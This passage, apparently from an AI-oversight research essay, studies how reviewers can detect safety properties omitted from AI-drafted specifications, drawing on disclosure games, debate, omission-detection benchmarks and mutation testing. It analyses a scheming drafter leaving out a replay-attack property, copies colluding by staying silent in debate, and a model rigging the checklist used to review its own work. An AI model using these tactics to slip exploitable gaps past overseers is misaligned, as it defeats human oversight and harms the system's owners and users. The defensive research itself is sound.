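If honest drafters omit the property half the time, 4,950 of their drafts lack it, and the probability that a draft without it came from a hostile drafter is 100/5,050, or about 2%. If they omit it one time in a hundred, only 99 of their drafts lack it, and the probability is 100/199, or about 50%.

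| Chance that an honest drafter omits the property | Probability of hostility if *s* = 0.1% | Probability of hostility if *s* = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 9% |
| 0.01 | 9% | 50% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 91% |

Equivalently, the omission multiplies the odds of hostility by 1/*h*, which is 2 when *h* is 0.5 and 100 when *h* is 0.01.

An omission becomes stronger evidence of bad intent as honest drafting improves. When honest drafts often omit properties, one more omission is weak evidence, and an overseer who treated each one as sabotage would nearly always be wrong. Current models seem closer to this case, judging by how often the specifications in Ma and colleagues' study covered too few functions, though that doesn't measure how often any single property is omitted. Making honest drafts more complete therefore also helps to expose dishonest ones.

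Nobody has measured *s* for any model, and the answer is very sensitive to it. The value of *h* must be specific to the property in question, since honest drafters forget some properties far more often than others. A hostile drafter may also have no use for this particular gap. If only one hostile drafter in ten has a use for it, the 50% in the table drops to about 9%.

Repeated omissions are harder to interpret than the formula suggests, because it treats the drafts as independent. If *h* is 0.5 and the same model omits the property in ten drafts, doubling the odds each time would raise them about a thousandfold. But a model that has never learned of the danger will omit the property every time, so the later omissions add no evidence to the first. A model that includes the property in only some drafts at least knows of it, and it would be worth checking how the drafts that omit it differ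 from the rest.

### Dangers the receiver has never conceived of

The formula is useful only once somebody has noticed the property is missing. The unravelling argument has the same weakness, because it assumes the receiver knows which question the sender left unanswered. Heifetz and colleagues drop this assumption.

In their example, the buyer knows that a good can be of low or high quality. The good may also have a characteristic that the buyer has never thought of, which makes a high-quality good even more attractive and a low-quality one less so. Until someone mentions it, the buyer values the good as though this characteristic were absent. The seller knows all this, and also knows that any statement about the characteristic, even a vague one, will make the buyer aware of it.

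A seller whose good has the characteristic mentions it if the good is high quality and keeps quiet if it is low quality. The buyer still infers low quality, because the unravelling argument still applies to quality, but then buys the amount that would be right for a low-quality good without the characteristic, which is too much for this one. The buyer reasons correctly but doesn't know the characteristic exists, so the seller's silence about it raises no suspicion.

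Here the receiver is worse off than in Dye's case. In the worked example above, the receiver suspected that the sender might be informed and partly corrected for this by lowering the guess from 3 to 2.6. A receiver who has never thought of the issue makes no correction.

This case is the closest in this section to drafting by a model that knows much more than its reviewers. The payment service is a mild example, since any security engineer has heard of replay attacks. A better example might be cryptographic software before the mid-1990s, when researchers first published attacks that recover secret keys by timing a computation. A reviewer before then would have seen nothing odd in a specification that didn't mention timing. A drafter with superhuman knowledge of a field could know of many dangers its reviewers have never heard of.

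Better drafting therefore has two opposite effects. It lowers *h* for the properties that reviewers know about, so an omission they notice is stronger evidence. But if the drafter knows more than the reviewers, it also increases the number of properties whose absence they would never notice. The formula helps overseers only with properties that they, or somebody they trust, know about.

An overseer can reasonably suspect that any draft misses something nobody has thought of, and this is a good reason to limit the damage a system can do. But the suspicion applies equally to every draft, whoever wrote it, so it can't help the overseer decide whether to accept a particular one.

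Some reviewers may also have thought of dangers that others have not. Li, Peitz and Zhao model a firm that sells to both aware and unaware consumers, and find that the firm is less likely to disclose as the unaware share grows. If the firm can target its information more precisely, it discloses more, because it can inform the aware consumers without alerting the others. This suggests letting every reviewer see all the questions the others ask and all the drafter's answers. Otherwise one reviewer may raise a danger and receive a satisfactory private answer, while the others never learn of the danger.

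Li and Schipper (2017), in *Disclosure under Unawareness*, tested the theory on 378 participants at the University of California, Davis. For 15 rounds, pairs of participants traded a good whose quality was 2 or 3. The seller knew the quality and could reveal it or stay vague, but could not lie. The seller earned 4 dollars for each unit sold, and the buyer did best by buying more when the quality was higher. In the sixteenth round, the good acquired a second characteristic. The experimenters told both players about it in half of the sessions and only the seller in the other half.

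When the good has the worst combination of characteristics, the theory predicts more unravelling if both players are aware of the new characteristic from the start than if only the seller is. Unravelling here means that the buyer purchases the amount that suits the worst combination. It occurred in 15 of 35 such cases (43%) where both players were aware of the characteristic, and in 5 of 23 (22%) where only the seller was aware of it at the start. The difference is in the predicted direction, but with so few cases, chance alone would produce one at least this large in that direction about one time in twelve. *Disclosure under Unawareness* (Li and Schipper, 2025), a later version of the study, again finds results consistent with the theory, but attributes them to buyers who became confused when sellers naively mentioned the characteristic. This is weak support, because the theory concerns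 sellers who keep quiet. The logical point seems safe without the experiment, since people can't draw conclusions from silence about something they have never thought of.

### How sceptical people are of silence

Even when both players knew about everything, fewer than half of those cases unravelled. Benndorf, Kübler and Normann describe incomplete unravelling as the common theme of the experimental literature, in which senders with middling news also conceal it.

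Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, ran the best-known version, a game much like the one with numbers from 1 to 5. Senders showed high numbers and withheld low ones. How much they withheld depended closely on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld numbers, at least without repeated feedback on their guesses.

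Farina and Leccese replicated the game with 60 students at the University of Maryland, who played 50 rounds in fixed roles and saw no results until the end. Another 60 students played a version in which the sender drew two numbers and could show both, either one or neither, and the receiver guessed each one separately. The table gives the share of their numbers that senders showed.

| Secret number | Shown in the one-number game | Shown in the two-number game |
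|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9% | 15.7% |
| 2 | 29.1% | 51.2% |
| 3 | 72.5% | 76.9% |
| 4 | 91.7% | 90.7% |
| 5 | 94.6% | 92.9% |

In the one-number game, receivers guessed 2.2 on average when the sender showed nothing. Under full unravelling the right guess would be 1, but senders also withheld higher numbers. Based on the reported counts, the withheld numbers averaged about 1.8, so receivers were too trusting even given how these senders behaved, though by less than half a point.

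The two-number game is more relevant here because a draft specification is also a partial disclosure. The payment draft states four good properties and omits a fifth. In the experiment, senders showed exactly one of their two numbers in 37% of rounds, and in most of those rounds they hid the lower one. Farina and Leccese had conjectured that seeing one number next to a blank would remind receivers that the sender had chosen what to show. Senders also expected this, predicting an average guess of 1.75 for a blank beside a visible number and 1.97 when both were blank. Instead, receivers' guesses for withheld numbers rose to 2.6 on average, while the withheld numbers averaged only about 1.9.

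If reviewers of specifications behave similarly, seeing several good properties will not make them more suspicious about what is missing, and may even reassure them. The experiment can't establish whether they do, because the players were students who earned about 19 dollars for an hour with abstract numbers, while professional reviewers have experience and usually more time. But the students' task was easier in one way, since their screens displayed "No message" wherever the sender had withheld a number, and a specification doesn't mark where a property is missing.

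One explanation for incomplete disclosure is that people carry out only the first step or two of the unravelling argument. Benndorf and colleagues find that models of such limited reasoning fit senders' behaviour well. Farina and Leccese also cite an experiment in which senders still failed to disclose fully when the receiver was a computer that could not be naive. A strong AI model could probably follow the argument to its end, so human senders may be a poor guide to its behaviour. The evidence on human receivers is more relevant, since people will presumably keep reviewing at least some of what models draft.

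Farina and Leccese report that disclosure rose almost to the level theory predicts in the version of Jin and colleagues' experiment where players received feedback and swapped roles. An overseer of specifications rarely gets such feedback, because nobody reveals afterwards what the drafter knew and left out. It is probably safer to make scepticism a fixed rule, so that the overseer rejects a draft if a proof is missing for any danger on the owner's list, than to rely on each reviewer to be suspicious at the right moment.

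### A second party with the opposite interest

A rule like that still doesn't help with a danger missing from the owner's list. Somebody else has to know of that danger and have a reason to mention it.

In a 1986 paper on relying on the information of interested parties, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts examined when competition can replace a receiver's scepticism. Suppose several parties all know the facts and can prove them, and the receiver naively believes whatever they show. Suppose also that whenever the receiver is about to make the wrong decision, at least one party would prefer the decision that the full facts support. That party can prevent the mistake by revealing everything, even if the receiver never asks why anyone was silent. With a single seller, no rival can reveal what the seller omits, so the receiver has to be sceptical of the seller's silence.

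This reasoning also applies to a receiver who has never thought of the issue, provided the receiver understands it once someone explains it. Heifetz and colleagues mention related work by Schipper and Woo on elections in which voters are unaware of some issues. In these elections, political competition and negative campaigning both affect how much voters learn, since a candidate may gain by raising an issue on which the opponent looks bad.

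Laboratory evidence on competition is fairly encouraging. Farina and Leccese describe an experiment by Sheth in which receivers could choose between two competing senders. Senders concealed significantly less than in the single-sender game. They expected receivers to choose whoever disclosed more, rather than to become more sceptical. But each sender could reveal only its own number, while an overseer needs someone who will reveal what the drafter has left out.

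### Debate about completeness

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed overseeing AI systems by having two of them argue against each other in front of a human judge, with each rewarded only for winning. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, so that the best strategy would be to tell the truth. In theory, if both sides play perfectly, a judge with limited computing time can settle any question in the large class PSPACE, whereas checking a single written argument covers only NP, which computer scientists believe is smaller.

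Applied to a specification, the debate is about whether the list of properties is complete:

1. The drafter submits the specification and claims that it rejects everything the overseer would reject.
2. The opponent, which earns a reward for refuting this, submits a behaviour. In the payment case, it could be that Ann signs one request for 10 and the service executes it twice.
3. A program checks that the behaviour satisfies every written property.
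4. The overseer decides whether the behaviour is acceptable.

If the behaviour passes the check and the overseer rejects it, it is a witness in the sense of the previous section, and the opponent wins. The opponent doesn't have to be trustworthy, because the program would catch any attempt to pass off a forbidden behaviour as one the specification allows, and a behaviour the overseer finds acceptable does not win. The opponent's position is about as favourable as a debater's can be, because a single witness refutes a claim of completeness, even for an overseer who had never thought of repeated requests.

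Irving and colleagues' experiment was close to a disclosure game. Two programs that could see a whole handwritten digit took turns revealing single pixels to a weak judge. They could choose which pixels to show but could not alter them. When the judge saw six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. This shows that opponents who can only select true facts can inform a judge well. However, the judge knew from the start that the answer was one of ten digits, but an overseer has no list of the properties that might be missing.

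### Obfuscated arguments

The best-known objection to debate is that a dishonest debater may produce an argument with so many steps that its opponent can't find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano described this problem in 2020 after experiments with human debaters. The honest side may be confident that one step is wrong, but if it can't say which, it sounds the same as a debater quibbling with a sound argument.

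A drafter could defend its specification by dividing all possible behaviours into 1,000 cases and claiming that the specification allows nothing bad in any of them. If one case contains the exploit and the opponent can't tell which, the judge has little basis for deciding whether the claim is true. Checking a single case at random would find the exploit one time in a thousand.

The machine check in step 3 limits the problem, because once the opponent has a witness, no argument by the drafter can change the fact that the specification accepts it. The drafter can still obfuscate by adding so much detail that a witness is hard to find, as with the thousand cases, or by arguing at great length that the behaviour the opponent found is harmless.

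In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) answer the objection by changing the rules. One debater, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability for each one and no longer has to identify the false one. The prover can then dispute one of these estimates, and the debate moves on to that smaller claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent. The main assumption is stability, which roughly means that small changes in the estimates don't overturn the conclusion.

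A claim of completeness can't easily meet the stability condition. Suppose the estimator thinks each of the 1,000 cases is 99.9% likely to be safe and treats them as independent. The chance that all of them are safe is then 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If it raised every estimate by a tenth of a percentage point, the chance would be 100%. The conclusion depends entirely on differences too small to estimate reliably, so this kind of argument seems to fall outside the guarantee. An overseer who saw the 37% would know not to rely on the drafter's argument, but not where the gap is, and might get the same figure for a specification with no gap. The new rules look more useful for a dispute about harm, where the conclusion may depend on several considerations that each matter substantially.

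### When the opponent doesn't help

Debate about a specification works only if the opponent knows of the danger. If the drafter and its opponent are copies of one model, an honest omission may well survive because neither copy knows of the danger. If the omission is deliberate, the drafter knows the exploit and the opponent very likely does too, so the outcome depends on whether the opponent will use that knowledge in the debate.

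The opponent may prefer not to report the gap. Suppose it earns *r* for reporting. If it stays quiet, it gains *v* from the exploit only if the gap survives, which has probability *q*. Reporting is therefore better for it only if *r* is greater than *qv*. A copy with the same hidden goal as the drafter might value the exploit so highly that no reward the overseer can offer would be enough, and it could reach the same decision as the drafter without communicating with it. The overseer has more influence over *q*. Each additional opponent that might report the gap lowers *q*, provided that the new opponent doesn't share the hidden goal. Milgrom and Roberts's condition fails when all the informed parties want the same wrong decision, however many of them there are.

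An opponent that knows the danger and wants to expose it can still lose if the overseer doesn't understand the harm. An overseer can easily grasp that one signed request was executed twice, but to expose the timing leak discussed earlier, the opponent would have to show two refusals that differ by a few thousandths of a second and explain why that matters. The drafter would truthfully reply that all computers vary a little in speed. The opponent's best course might be to carry out the attack on a test system and tell the owner the balance of an account it had no permission to read. The opponent may have no such demonstration for an exploit whose harm appears only after years, or is visible only to experts in a field where the overseer trusts none.

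## Experiments on whether reviewers notice missing content

Nobody can certify from the text alone that a specification is complete, but a good reviewer might still notice most gaps. Experiments can measure how often reviewers do this, and psychologists were studying a version of the question long before language models existed.

### People and shortened lists

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published experiments with fault trees, diagrams engineers use to list the ways a system can fail. Their tree of reasons why a car might not start had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, other engine trouble and vandalism, and a last branch for "all other problems". Participants estimated what share of failures belonged to each branch, and those who saw the whole tree gave "all other problems" about 8%.

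Other participants saw a tree with three of the branches removed, so the removed causes now belonged under "all other problems". When the starting system, ignition and vandalism were gone, that remaining branch should have received 47%, based on the estimates of participants who saw the full tree, but participants gave it 14%. When the battery, fuel and other engine trouble were gone, it should have received 61%, but participants gave it 23%. Professional mechanics also underestimated the branch, giving it 22% when it should have received 44%.

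Laurette Dubé-Rioux and Edward Russo found the same neglect ten years later among hospitality managers judging why a restaurant might fail. Edward Hirt and John Castellan pointed out that some participants may have moved a removed cause to a related branch, for instance by counting a flat battery as a fault in the starting system. Those people hadn't forgotten the cause, so the original figures may overstate the neglect.

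Participants in these studies estimated how much was missing but did not have to find what was missing, so the results don't give a detection rate for reviewers. They do suggest that a tidy list makes people think little has been left out. The owner of the payment service, reading four sensible properties, would probably underestimate how much the draft leaves unspecified.

### Models that can see the original

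The easiest test of whether a reviewer notices an omission provides both the complete text and the shortened one. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 language models this way. Its 4,302 items are poems, sequences of numbers and code changes from GitHub, with about a tenth of the lines deleted, and each model had to list what was missing. The benchmark's score, F1, combines the share of missing lines that a model lists with the share of listed lines that really are missing, and a perfect score is 100%. An ordinary file-comparison program could do the task almost without error.

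The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning, averaged 71.2%. It scored 95.4% on the number sequences but only 30.9% on the code changes, where no model got above 40%.

Models noticed insertions far more easily than omissions. Fu and colleagues also tested three of the models by adding lines from the Harry Potter books instead of deleting lines. These models scored about 99.5% on the poems and at least 86.2% on the code. Their scores on omissions were 56.9% lower on average. Lines from Harry Potter are conspicuous in a code change, so this comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference.

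Fu and colleagues suspect that models miss deletions because the attention mechanism, the part of a language model that looks up relevant pieces of the text, has nothing to look up where a line was deleted. Performance rose by 35.7% on average when they put a visible marker at each deletion, which supports this explanation. Markers can't serve as a remedy, because placing them requires already knowing where the gaps are. The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which suggests that a single safety property missing from a specification would be harder to notice than several.

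These scores are now mostly of historical interest, because the models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier and newer ones very likely do better when they have both texts. Reviewing a specification is harder. Even when a source document exists, the draft doesn't copy it line by line, so the reviewer has to recognise missing content by its meaning.

### Missing facts in clinical notes

The most thorough study of whether reviewers notice missing content comes from medicine. Some doctors now use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. A second language model, called a judge, usually checks the draft against the transcript and reports problems. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such judges detect missing facts. Fox works at Composo, which builds tools for evaluating AI systems, and the detection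 method that he and his co-authors recommend is partly their own design.

They built 500 pairs of notes. Each pair had one complete note, judged against an audited list of facts from the transcript, and a copy with one planted error. In 298 pairs the error was a missing fact, such as an allergy to an antibiotic. In the other 202 it was an added or altered statement. Removing a fact was difficult because real notes repeat facts. A panel of models rejected 44% of the attempts to delete every trace of a fact, mostly because the fact still appeared somewhere or the note no longer read naturally.

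Fox and colleagues then tested eight simple judge designs, which differed in whether the prompt asked about completeness as well as accuracy, whether the judge gave a yes-or-no verdict or a score, and whether it answered once or eight times. The main measure was how often a judge rated the flawed note below the complete version, with ties counting as half, so guessing would score 0.50. The eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions.

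In real use, the judge has to decide whether to flag a single note without a complete version to compare it with. The best design that gave scores flagged 8.3% of notes with a missing fact and 6.5% of complete notes, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The best yes-or-no design flagged 42% of notes with a missing fact, but also 32% of complete notes.

Most of the obvious improvements failed. Asking about completeness, asking for a score and asking eight times all helped a little with the pairs and hardly at all with single notes. One judge, which Composo uses in its own product, had a line in its prompt saying that omissions are not errors. Deleting the line didn't help. Adding an instruction to report omissions raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6%, though the judge still flagged 12.1% of complete notes. Fox and colleagues used an optimisation program to rewrite the prompts. The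 rewritten prompts that did better on the 20 consultations used to select them did no better on 47 new ones.

These failures partly depend on the model. A Gemini judge, given one of the same prompts, flagged about 20% of notes with a missing fact and at most 3.6% of complete notes. It still scored much lower on omissions (0.68) than on additions (0.96).

People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. The comparison is loose because the task and texts were different, and the result is only mildly reassuring because the physicians missed most of both.

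### Presence checks

Detection improved when Fox and colleagues replaced the general question of whether anything was missing with a separate question about each fact. A model listed the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, and a judge then said whether the note contained each one. This kind of closed question is a presence check. An example for the payment draft would be "Does any property forbid executing a signed request twice?"

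They did this in two ways. The first was a pipeline of separate steps, which also graded the importance of each fact and flagged a note if any critical fact was absent. The second was a single prompt, written by the optimisation program, that told the judge to list the facts and then check them one by one. This prompt had performed poorly when the judge had no room to reason, but it became the best detector in the study once the judge had room to follow the instructions.

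| Method | Flags among notes with a missing fact | Flags among complete notes |
|---|---|---|
| Best design that gives a score | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Best yes-or-no design | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Pipeline of presence checks | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt that lists and checks | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The single prompt still fails to flag nearly two thirds of the notes with a missing fact, and about four in ten of those where the fact was critical. It also gives only a score, while the pipeline names the missing fact. Someone reviewing a specification would much rather know which fact is missing.

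Giving the judge a list of facts accounts for less than a third of the improvement. On Fox and colleagues' held-out pairs, a plain judge scored 0.57 on omissions. The same judge with the pipeline's list of facts in its prompt, still giving one overall score, reached 0.63. A simpler version of the pipeline, with a separate verdict on every fact, reached 0.79. More reasoning also helped the plain judge, but it reached only 0.70 even with the list and a large reasoning budget.

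How the reviewer combines the verdicts also affects how many omissions are caught. One absent fact among about 38 hardly changes an average. When Fox and colleagues averaged the verdicts into a coverage score and set the threshold so that 2.1% of complete notes were flagged, they caught 7.6% of the omissions. Using the same verdicts, flagging any absent critical fact caught 20.6% at the same false alarm rate. An overall grade for a specification would probably hide a single missing property similarly.

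The test may favour the pipeline, because Fox and colleagues built it by listing facts from transcripts, which is also how the pipeline works. They reply that a deliberately crude method, with its own prompts and a different model extracting the facts, separated the pairs about as well. The rates from this test don't carry over to real notes. On 261 notes from commercial products, the pipeline flagged 52% of those with a verified omission and 22% of those that a panel had cleared. The single prompt flagged 85% and 44%, respectively. Some of the cleared notes may really have been incomplete. With a stricter threshold, the single prompt caught 32% of the omissions and flagged 5% of the cleared notes.

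The pipeline's coverage score, which checks whether each listed fact is present, was worse than all eight simple designs at telling a note with added or altered content from its twin, because an invented statement doesn't remove any of the listed facts. Someone still has to check separately that the draft's contents are correct.

Both methods did poorly when the missing fact was restated elsewhere in the note. In 57 pairs, Fox and colleagues had removed the main statement of a fact but left a restatement, usually under a different heading. The pipeline caught none of these and the single prompt caught four. A restated fact is arguably not missing from a note, but in a specification only the properties bind the implementer. Suppose the introduction to the payment draft states that every request is unique, but no property requires the service to enforce this. A reviewer who asks whether the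 draft mentions repeated requests will find that it does, so it is safer to ask which property forbids them.

### Why judging is easier than listing

Chen and colleagues, who proved that a reviewer can't certify a list as complete, also tested models as reviewers. They took sets of synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, and either added two wrong words or deleted two right ones. They asked a model to repair each list. A Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters removed 71% of the added words but restored only 10% of the deleted ones. A 14-billion-parameter version removed 86% and restored 15%.

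The 72-billion-parameter version restored 38% of the deleted words, but this may not be progress, because it also suggested far more words in general. When nothing was missing, it still suggested more than five unwarranted additions per list.

Since people can disagree about synonyms, Chen and colleagues repeated the test with lists that follow an exact rule, such as all the words with a double letter among 15 words shown to the reviewer. The reviewer was GPT-5.1, a much stronger model. It caught 94% of the planted extras and restored 64% of the omissions. But it also removed words from 64% of correct lists and added words to 54% of them. Subtracting these false alarms leaves 30 percentage points for extras and 9 for omissions, and the 9-point difference could be due to chance.

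An overseer might still want a reviewer like this. If it proposes ten extra properties for every draft, good or bad, somebody has to consider each one, but judging a named property is much easier than thinking of it. Another of these experiments gave models 15 words and a rule. The Qwen models scored between 0.60 and 0.77, depending on size, when they judged the words one at a time, and between 0.26 and 0.48 when they had to write out the matching words. GPT-5.1, with reasoning switched off, scored 0.93 on judging and 0.67 on listing. A presence check replaces the listing task with a judging task, though somebody still has to supply the list of properties to check.

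With reasoning switched on, the difference almost vanished. The score for GPT-5.1's own lists rose to 0.98, the same as for its judgements. Even the small Qwen models scored about 0.98 or higher when Chen and colleagues had them write a short program to test each word, and ran it. So the weakness isn't a fixed limit of language models. But both remedies rely on an exact rule that generates the whole set, and the owner of a payment service has no such rule for "everything I would object to".

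In the experiment closest to drafting a specification, Chen and colleagues had models write test suites for small programs from a short description, then ran the tests on programs known to be correct or faulty. Unexpectedly, suites from the largest Qwen model rejected 97% of the faulty programs but accepted only 42% of the correct ones. The tests specified wrong outputs or imposed requirements that were not in the description. Reasoning raised the share of correct programs accepted from 49% to 79% for Claude Opus 4.8 but did not improve it for GPT-5.1.

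Those suites were too strict, so they provide no evidence that models tend to leave safety properties out, which would make a specification too lenient. But Ma and colleagues found that model-written specifications often covered too few functions, so whether a model requires too much or too little seems to depend on what it is asked to write.

Chen and colleagues also describe a system that produces school assessments, in which a model drafted each answer key and then reviewed it adversarially over several rounds. Wrong entries became rarer with each round, but omissions increased. They consider this only suggestive because the automated grader that classified the errors confirmed its own failing verdicts just 25% of the time. If reviewers of specifications also tend to delete whatever looks doubtful, repeated review could remove properties that the overseer needs.

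### What a narrow question leaves out

A presence check works by narrowing the reviewer's task. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, shows that narrowing a task can lead models to leave out important findings. He wrote 64 short radiology scenarios, each describing a lung nodule and a dangerous finding that nobody had asked about, such as air trapped around a lung and pressing on the heart. Four models mentioned the dangerous finding practically every time when asked for all clinically significant findings, but often left it out when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule.

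| Model | Mentions the danger when asked for a work-up of the nodule |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% |

When Shin told the models to report only the nodule, they never mentioned the danger, but that only shows that they followed the instruction. The request for a work-up is more informative because it leaves the model free to mention other things. The size of the effect varied widely across the seven models he tested, and one flagship model largely resisted it. The effect was also weaker in a set of driving scenarios, where the hazards were more obvious.

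People also tend to miss things they aren't looking for. Shin cites an experiment in which 83% of radiologists searching a scan for lung nodules failed to report a gorilla pasted into the scan. In another, eleven of twelve ophthalmologists missed signs of iron toxicity after being asked to rule out melanoma.

A checklist makes someone reviewing a specification more likely to catch the dangers on it, but may make them less likely to mention any others. Suppose the owner of the payment service sends a reviewer twelve questions, none of them about repeated requests. A reviewer who knows all about replay attacks may answer the twelve questions without mentioning such attacks. This extrapolates from radiology to specifications, but the mechanism seems general enough to plan for.

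The natural response is to give the two jobs to different reviewers. Shin tried this using an independent critic with an open-ended instruction. In a test with 24 scenarios, the critic recovered every finding that the first model had omitted.

Shin's critic had an advantage, though, because the scenario it read contained the dangerous findings, whereas a draft specification doesn't contain the property it omits. The judges in the clinical-notes study were also asked an open question, and they did badly even with the transcript. An open-ended critic of a specification would probably do better with a sample of the behaviours that the specification accepts, because it could then read any bad behaviour in the sample, as Shin's critic could read the dangerous findings.

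### What to check a specification against

Fu and colleagues gave their models the full poem, and Fox and colleagues gave theirs the transcript. In both cases, the reviewer could read another text that contained what the draft left out. Specifications often have no such text, since the owner's request may be a single sentence. Better candidates for comparison are contracts, laws, industry checklists, reports of past incidents, the code of the system being replaced, or a second draft by somebody else, which a later section examines.

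In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), who work at the company Hosho, measured how much a judge depends on the material it can see. They varied that material across seven public datasets and kept everything else the same. In one dataset, the judges had to say whether a source supports a claim, a task on which chance is 0.50. Three judges scored between 0.57 and 0.59 without the source and between 0.78 and 0.80 with it. Although the judges' prices differed by a factor of 10 or more, the best judge without the source did much worse than the worst judge with it.

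Reviewing without the source can also make a draft worse. Kumar and colleagues had a model revise its answers after feedback from a judge that couldn't see the instructions the answers had to follow. The share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%. Telling the model to revise without any feedback raised the share to 87%. A reviewer who has never seen the owner's requirements may do similar damage by sending confident corrections to the drafter.

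Substitutes for the source worked badly in some cases. For news summaries, a judge that saw a correct reference summary instead of the article did no better than one that saw neither. Showing the judge both the article and the reference summary erased 82% of the gain in precision from showing the article alone. Many different summaries of an article can be correct, which may be why one of them is a poor standard for the others. For reviewers checking for missing properties, these results favour providing the original material rather than a summary of it. This conclusion is tentative because the experiments mostly concern wrong statements, and most of the numerical predictions that Kumar and colleagues derived from their theory failed.

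The clinical-notes study supports the same conclusion. Before building their own test, Fox and colleagues compared 98 reference notes written by clinicians with transcripts of the same consultations. Every note differed from its transcript in at least one way that mattered, and in the larger of the two collections, more than half of the discrepancies were missing facts. A list of requirements that a careful person compiles from interviews with the owner probably has gaps too.

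Kumar and colleagues recommend giving a judge only the passages of a source that are most relevant to the claims under review. They found that with the most relevant 11% of a source, a judge could still find 98% of the errors it could find with the whole source. This is sensible when the errors are in the draft, but it would be risky for finding omissions. The passage about a missing property may not resemble anything in the draft, so a program that keeps only the passages nearest to the draft could discard the one the reviewer needs.

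A scheming drafter may also have written the source. Let *c* be the probability that the list of items to check includes the decisive danger, and let *d* be the probability that a presence check on that item reveals the gap. The checks then find the gap with probability *c* × *d*, which is 72% if *c* is 0.8 and *d* is 0.9. Most of the techniques above raise *d*. If the drafter supplies the list, it can leave the danger out, which makes *c* zero, and the checks will miss the gap however high *d* is.

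Suppose the owner of the payment service asks the model to condense the industry's security guidance into twelve requirements, then asks the same model for a specification. The model leaves out how to handle repeated requests from both. The reviewer checks the specification for each of the twelve requirements and finds them all. If the owner reacts like the participants who saw the shortened fault trees, this review will reassure the owner more than having no review would.

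Fox and colleagues' pipeline hides the draft note from the model that lists the facts, which keeps an honest model from anchoring on what is already written. It does not protect against a scheming model that both writes the draft and lists the facts, because that model can deliberately leave the same item out of both without seeing the draft.

An owner could test whoever compiles the list by giving them source texts with known contents. Fox and colleagues did this with consultations they wrote themselves, and their extraction step recovered 646 of 650 facts. Such a test reveals carelessness, but a scheming model would pass it by omitting only the item whose absence would benefit it. For the payment service, the simplest precaution is to give the reviewer the original security guidance, including its entry on replay attacks.

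## Tests of specifications against deliberately faulty programs

A list of requirements doesn't help a reviewer check a draft specification if a scheming drafter wrote the list, but a working program can serve instead. If the owner of the payment service has a program that behaves well, engineers can break it on purpose in many ways and count how many of the broken versions the specification rejects. This can reveal a missing property that the engineers hadn't thought of, provided they introduce a fault that the property would have caught.

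Computer scientists proposed this technique, mutation testing, in the 1970s as a way to judge test suites. Applied to a specification, it has four steps:

1. An engineer takes a program that meets the specification and makes one small change, such as deleting a check or reversing a comparison.
2. The engineer keeps the result if it misbehaves. Some changes make no difference to what the program does, and those prove nothing.
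3. A verifier checks the faulty program against the specification.
4. If the verifier finds a violation, the specification has rejected the faulty program. If it finds none, the faulty program is a survivor.

A survivor does something wrong that the specification permits, so it supplies a witness.

### Breaking the payment service

Suppose the owner's program has one safeguard for each of the five properties. Removing one safeguard at a time gives five faulty programs, which the engineer checks against the draft with properties (1) to (4).

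| Safeguard removed | What the faulty program can do | Property in the draft that rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Balance check | Pay 10 from an account that holds 5 | (1) |
| Matching credit | Debit Ann without crediting Ben | (2) |
| Signature check | Debit Ann when she has signed nothing | (3) |
| Log entry | Move money without recording it | (4) |
| Duplicate check | Execute one signed request ten times | None |

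The draft rejects four of the five faulty programs, a score of 80%. Knowing which program it accepts is more useful than knowing the score. A reviewer who has never heard of replay attacks can see that the draft accepts a service with no duplicate check, and can ask why the original program had one.

The score can mislead, because a verifier may fail on a faulty program for reasons unrelated to the specification. *Spec-Harness* examines a published mutation score for Java specifications that counts every failed verification as a rejection. Across 55 specifications, 27% of the rejections came from a postcondition that ruled out the faulty program. In another 32%, the verifier ran out of time, and most of the rest were other failures in the altered code. On one small method, a specification that required nothing scored 9%. If the verifier ran out of time on the payment program without its duplicate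 check, the timeout would count as a rejection and the owner would see a score of five out of five.

*Spec-Harness* avoids this by having the prover attempt two proofs, one that the specification accepts a given behaviour and one that it rejects that behaviour. It counts only cases where one proof succeeds. The older score still ranked those 55 specifications closer to human judgement than the new one did, so the older score is a reasonable way to compare specifications, though a poor way to establish that one has no gap.

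### A program that never had the safeguard

If the owner's program had never checked for duplicates, there would be only four safeguards to remove. The draft would reject all four faulty programs and score 100%, but Ann could still lose her money.

The test treats whatever the program does as correct, including the repeated payments this program permits. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trains models to write specifications for existing code, states this limitation explicitly. It defines completeness relative to the program, so completeness measures how tightly a specification describes the code and can't recover "intent that is not present in the code".

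The test can even penalize an honest drafter. If the drafter includes property (5), the owner's program no longer satisfies the specification. A benchmark that treats the program as correct would mark this better specification as wrong, provided its tests send the same request twice.

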